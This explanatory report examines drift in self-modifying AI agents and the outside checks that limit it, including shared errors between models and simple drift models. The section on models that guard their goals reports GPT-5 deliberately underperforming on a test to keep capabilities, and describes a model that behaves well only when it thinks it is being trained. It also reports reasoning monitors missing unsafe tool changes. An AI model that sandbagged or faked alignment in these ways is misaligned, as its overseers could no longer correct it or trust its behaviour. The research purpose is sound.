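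Das and colleagues attribute a failure to self-modification if the changed agent fails, its twin stays safe, and a judging model rates the link between an earlier change and the failure at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Across three recent models, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 44 percent, and their unchanged twins failed none. The twins failed none because of how the tests were designed. The researchers started with tests that an unchanged agent had passed, then had a program rewrite them to find versions that only the changed agent would fail. The 44 percent therefore shows that such failures exist and are easy to find, but it is little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

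A fairer comparison includes every version the program tried. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent), and the twins failed 833 (24 percent). Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242. These two numbers should be about equal if self-modification made no difference, so the effect is real. But the 242 cases suggest that many of the 514 were chance differences between two runs. Even this comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the program was searching for tests that the changed agents would fail.

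The method also can't identify with certainty which change caused a failure, because the twin lacks everything the changed agent has learned. Das and colleagues acknowledge that to attribute a failure to one tool or note, they would need a copy of the changed agent without that item. The judge was Kimi K2.5, which was also one of the three models tested.

Self-modification made the agents more useful. They completed 47 percent of the test tasks, compared with 36 percent for the twins. In the selected tests, agents that changed their tools failed 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those that changed their instructions and 37 percent for those that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

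Flaws like that are hard to detect from an agent's reasoning, which can be sound even when the tool it calls does something unsafe. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checked Kimi K2.5's reasoning for signs of trouble. It caught about 90 percent of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions or memory, but only 55 percent from agents that had changed their tools.

The changed agents also became worse at handling uncertainty. After self-modification, Kimi K2.5 kept an unsupported claim in 70 percent of its reasoning traces, compared with 43 percent for its twin. It explicitly identified a claim as unsupported in 11 percent, compared with 25 percent for the twin. Das and colleagues found that some of the agents' updates to their own notes had taught them to value complete and decisive answers even when they lacked the data.

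### Models that guard their goals

The agents discussed so far lost some of their safe behaviour as they learned. A model could also resist such changes by predicting how its actions will affect its training and acting to protect its current goals.

When reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another, training changes nothing if every attempt gives the rewarded answer. The model's reasons for that answer also stay the same, so a model that behaved well only to avoid being changed could keep other goals.

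Models already show some of the necessary reasoning. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in a test to avoid losing capabilities it could use to pursue a long-term goal. It deceived less often than o3, an earlier model, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected its behaviour. This is evidence that a model can protect its means of reaching a goal it has been given, and weaker evidence that it has lasting values of its own that it would protect.

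OpenAI has also seen models reason about what a training or test environment rewards. Late in one training process, this reasoning became so elaborate that OpenAI struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

Resistance to change could sometimes be useful. The models that trained themselves on coding tasks would have been safer if they had resisted losing their habit of refusing harmful requests. But the same resistance would protect a bad goal equally well, just as sharpening strengthens a favoured answer whether it is right or wrong.

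A model can also be mistaken about which values its developers want it to keep. OpenAI gives the example of an alignment test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. The model may recognize the test but wrongly conclude that it rewards models that always obey. If the model then tried to preserve what it thought its developers wanted, it would preserve obedience to dangerous instructions.

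Developers would find that kind of mistake especially hard to correct. An agent that has forgotten a rule may follow it again after a reminder, but a model that is protecting a mistaken goal might give the right answers whenever it thinks it is in training and return to its own goal when it thinks training is over.

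## What counts as an outside signal, and how much is needed

A model that grades its own work tends to reinforce its existing biases, so correction is most useful when it comes from a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes. How much correction an agent needs depends on how quickly its errors develop and how many of them the outside signal can reveal.

### Seven ways to check one note

The charity's agent could check Monday's "up 5 percentage points" figure in at least seven ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how independent they are of whatever caused the error.

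| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading in the same context | Slips that the visible text contradicts | Anything the context has made look normal |
| Same model, fresh context | Errors caused by the agent's own history | Errors caused by the model's training |
| Several samples and a vote | Random slips | A wrong answer the model usually gives |
| A different model | Habits peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models make |
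| A program or proof checker | Any breach of what it tests | Anything nobody told it to test |
| Results in the world | Errors that change the outcome | Errors whose effects come late or never |
| A person | Errors in the work or in the goal itself | Whatever the person doesn't see or can't judge |

Rereading, starting over and voting aren't external correction, but they can still help. For example, clearing the context helped agents that were copying their own past trades.

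Besides being independent, a check has to be able to detect the error. A program that adds up a spreadsheet is independent and reliable, but it won't catch a 5 entered where there should be a 4. The order in the table can also change with the circumstances. A trustee who reads only the agent's summary may be a less independent check than a second model that opens the paper.

### How often models make the same mistake

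A second model is often the only affordable check on work that no program can test. Its value depends on how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split that rate into two parts:

shared error rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the charity's agent accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second model accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the share of false claims that both accept is 0.5 percent. If the agent makes every mistake that the second model makes, that share is 5 percent. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of open-weight models, which would make the share 2.1 percent.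 The agent would then make more than two fifths of the second model's mistakes, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

Choosing a checker from another model family made little difference. In one test, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the shared error rate only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another, the shared error rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Both tests read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, not from their written answers. The shared error rate varied far more from one pair of models to the next, so a charity choosing a checker should probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

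Adding more models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. On open-ended maths, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed together on 5.2 percent of problems, so no method that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8 percent. The shared failure rate was 7.9 percent for code and 12.7 percent for graduate-level science questions without answer options. The maths figure comes from just 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would also make every model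 look wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation φ,

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 percent. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

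Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting, though the comparison with people is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

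Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely than weak ones to make the same mistakes as each other. But they also make fewer mistakes, so the number they share can still fall.

An evaluator can detect some of a model's errors without an answer key. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, one of those verdicts must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues count the pairs of opposite claims on which two models both contradict themselves, which gives a minimum for the errors they share. In models' written verdicts, such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The charity's agent would make this kind of mistake on Thursday,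 accepting that attendance rose by 5 points and denying that it rose by 4.

### What more thinking can add

A second model that read only the spreadsheet on Thursday would have no reason to doubt the 5 either, because it would have the same evidence as the agent. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, turns this into a general argument. It concerns *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply it to models that train on their own output, and the same steps apply to an agent working from its own notes:

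1. There is a fact about the world, such as the true change in attendance.
2. The agent's next state depends only on its present state and on random choices unrelated to that fact.
3. Processing one thing can't increase its mutual information with another.
4. So the agent's later states never contain more information about the fact than its present state does.

Step 3 is the theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 2. Step 2 routinely fails for ordinary agents, because a web page or a test result can bring in new information. It holds while an agent works only from its notes, and for any fact that none of its incoming information is relevant to.

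The conclusion limits what the agent can know, but it doesn't imply that the agent gets worse. An agent that preserved its notes perfectly would stay at the same level forever. The limit also applies to information, not accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a model that wrote and answered its own maths questions for 15 rounds and was rewarded when its answers agreed. Its accuracy peaked at round 4 and began a lasting decline at round 9. The early gain required no new information about maths and probably came from sharpening.

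AlphaZero learned to play board games at a very high level by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses AlphaZero as an example of how computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding that move takes computation.

The theorem and the example are compatible. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) distinguishes the information in a body of data from the part that a limited reader can extract. Suppose a list has 1,024 entries, one of which is marked at random. The list contains 10 bits of information about where the mark is. A reader who inspects half the entries gains 5.5 bits on average, and one who inspects them all gains all 10. Inspecting more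 entries lets the reader extract more of the information already in the list without adding any to it.

AlphaZero could turn so much computation into skill because it had a perfect checker. The rules of the game determine who won, however the program had evaluated its position. They stay the same as the program changes, and applying them takes almost no computation. Without such a standard, more practice won't necessarily lead to improvement. Zenil and colleagues point out that if a model's only objective is to reproduce its predecessor's output, the best possible successor is identical to the predecessor. Even a checker may not be enough. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds that a model learns from its own exercises only if they are neither too simple nor too hard for it.

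### Work and values without a rulebook

Open-ended work has no complete equivalent of the rules of chess. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a system studying an unfamiliar physical process, which has to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish between rival explanations. Because the system designs its own tests, a mistake in its understanding can also lead to flawed tests.

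Parts of such work still have fixed rules. In the charity's project, a program can recompute every percentage from the figures in the papers, confirm that each study appeared in a journal, and block outgoing email. But no program can settle whether a comparison group was fair or whether the review asked the right question. The best available check on those questions is new evidence or another informed judgement, and both can be wrong.

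Values are harder still, because the agent needs to know what people want. The charity's agent has a lot of evidence of this from its instructions and from everything its model learned in training. Thinking longer can help it use that evidence. For example, it might work out that a ban on contacting anyone also covers filling in a web form. But two charities could give identical instructions and want different things in a case that neither foresaw. If nothing else in the agent's evidence distinguishes the two charities, it can't work out what its own charity wants by thinking longer, and would have to ask.

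Some of this correction can happen before the run. If a charity answers twenty difficult hypothetical cases in advance, it gives the agent information the agent couldn't have worked out by reflection. Reinserting rules after compaction would preserve those answers, but it couldn't extend them to a case that differs from all twenty.

### How much correction keeps drift in check

Suppose that an agent's work drifts from its goal by d points an hour, on some scale of deviation, and that an hourly check removes a share k of the deviation that has built up. Then

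deviation after t hours = (d ÷ k) × (1 − (1 − k)ᵗ)

The last factor approaches 1, so the deviation settles at d ÷ k, where each check removes as much as an hour's work adds. With d = 0.5 and k = 10 percent, that level is 5 points. With no checks, the deviation grows by half a point every hour without limit.

| Hours worked | No checks | k = 1% | k = 10% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
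| 24 | 12 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 168 (one week) | 84 | 40.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Limit | none | 50 | 5 | 1 |

In this model, even a weak check eventually stops the growth, but the limit may be too high to be useful. Over the first ten hours, an agent with a 1 percent check looks almost the same as one with none.

Rare but thorough checks leave larger temporary deviations. If someone checks once a day and removes 90 percent of the deviation each time, it swings between about 1.3 points just after a check and 13.3 points just before the next.

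A later check can't undo some acts, such as sending an email. If a steady deviation of 5 points carries a 0.1 percent chance per hour of doing something irreversible, the chance over a week is about 15 percent, and it keeps rising even though the deviation stays the same. These acts need a check beforehand, such as a request for approval.

The model also assumes that checks can detect every kind of error. Suppose they miss a tenth of the drift, perhaps because the checker is a second model that makes the same mistakes. The detected part settles at 4.5 points, but the undetected part grows without limit at 0.05 points an hour, reaching 8.4 points after a week. More frequent checks of the same kind wouldn't help, because k is zero for the errors they miss. A different kind of check might catch those errors, even if it is less accurate overall.

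Existing deviation may also cause further drift, as premise 3 claims. If each hour's drift is d plus a share g of the existing deviation, the limit becomes d ÷ (k − g). With g at 5 percent, the deviation in the main example settles at 10 points instead of 5. With g at 10 percent or more, it grows without limit. The amount of correction needed therefore depends heavily on how strongly errors cause further errors, which differs a lot between models.

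An agent also can't rely on checks that keep getting weaker. Zenil and colleagues show that a single initial error can disappear even if the corrections shrink towards zero. Removing a half, then a third, then a quarter of the remaining error, and so on, is enough, but removing a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth never removes more than half of the original error. A working agent, however, keeps adding new errors. If it adds d every hour, the total error keeps growing even under the first schedule, at roughly half the rate it would without correction.

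### Small corrections in practice

Recursive training is the closest measured case to this model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image-generating models that train on their own output plus a share α of fresh data. It shows that, for small errors, the contribution to the squared error from an error made m generations ago shrinks in proportion to (1 − α)²ᵐ. An error made ten generations earlier still has 12 percent of its original effect with 10 percent fresh data, and about a millionth with 50 percent.

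They also ran 20 generations on a simple artificial dataset. With 10 percent fresh data, the output spread further and further from the original. With 50 percent it spread moderately, and with 90 percent it stayed stable. They prove that if every generation adds at least a minimum error, the deviation can't vanish, just as d ÷ k stays above zero.

The choice of what to correct can matter more than the amount. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on maths problems by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote on most problems and the true answer on up to 20 percent of them. In one version, they chose the problems to reward by true answer at random. In another, they used small classifiers to choose problems where the vote was probably wrong and would push training furthest in the wrong direction. The table gives average scores on six maths tests.

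| Model size | Votes only | 20% true answers, random | 20% true answers, targeted | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Supplying true answers for randomly chosen questions barely helped, and training still collapsed. Supplying them for targeted questions closed between 55 and 88 percent of the gap between voting and full correction. For the smallest model, supplying true answers for a targeted 40 percent of questions matched full correction.

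Part of the targeted version's improvement came from discarding problems whose votes seemed unreliable but which did not seem worth a true answer. When Wang and colleagues used full knowledge of the answers to choose which problems to correct, but kept all the remaining votes, scores were lower on all three models. A small amount of correction may therefore help more if the agent also stops learning from its least reliable judgements. Discarding votes also depended on external correction, because the classifiers used true answers to learn which votes to distrust.

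The timing of outside correction may matter less in training than during a run. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that adding a limited amount of outside data had about the same effect on the final model at any stage of training. A model in training can unlearn an early mistake before anyone uses it, but a running agent may act on a mistake before the correction arrives.

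Correction takes the least effort for problems that are easier to check than to solve. He and colleagues give the example of integration in calculus, where finding the formula is hard but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. Even an unreliable checker can be good enough. In the Countdown experiment, the model's accuracy in judging its own solutions settled somewhere above 50 percent, yet its solutions kept improving.

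*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* provides the most direct evidence about correction during a run. The researchers trained one model to watch another search for answers and intervene when it went off track. The searcher's score rose from 42.7 to 49.4 with an average of 0.93 interventions per task. A model trained the same way to check the work only at the end raised the score by about 2 points.

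The same model was much less useful as a watcher before training, adding only 1.8 points. When the untrained watcher supervised a team of five agents and intervened at every handover, it lowered their score by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of steps they took. After training, it raised the team's score by 5.3 points. In terms of the drift model, a poor check can add more deviation than it removes.

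The watcher had no access to the right answers during a run, but it had received external correction before the run, because its training rewarded interventions that led to right answers. Some of the benefit carried over to new searchers, as the watcher improved three it had never trained with by 6 to 16 points. It was also a stronger model than the first searcher, so part of the gain may have come from its greater ability rather than its independence. The searches averaged only about six steps, too few to show whether one intervention per task would be enough for an agent that works all week.
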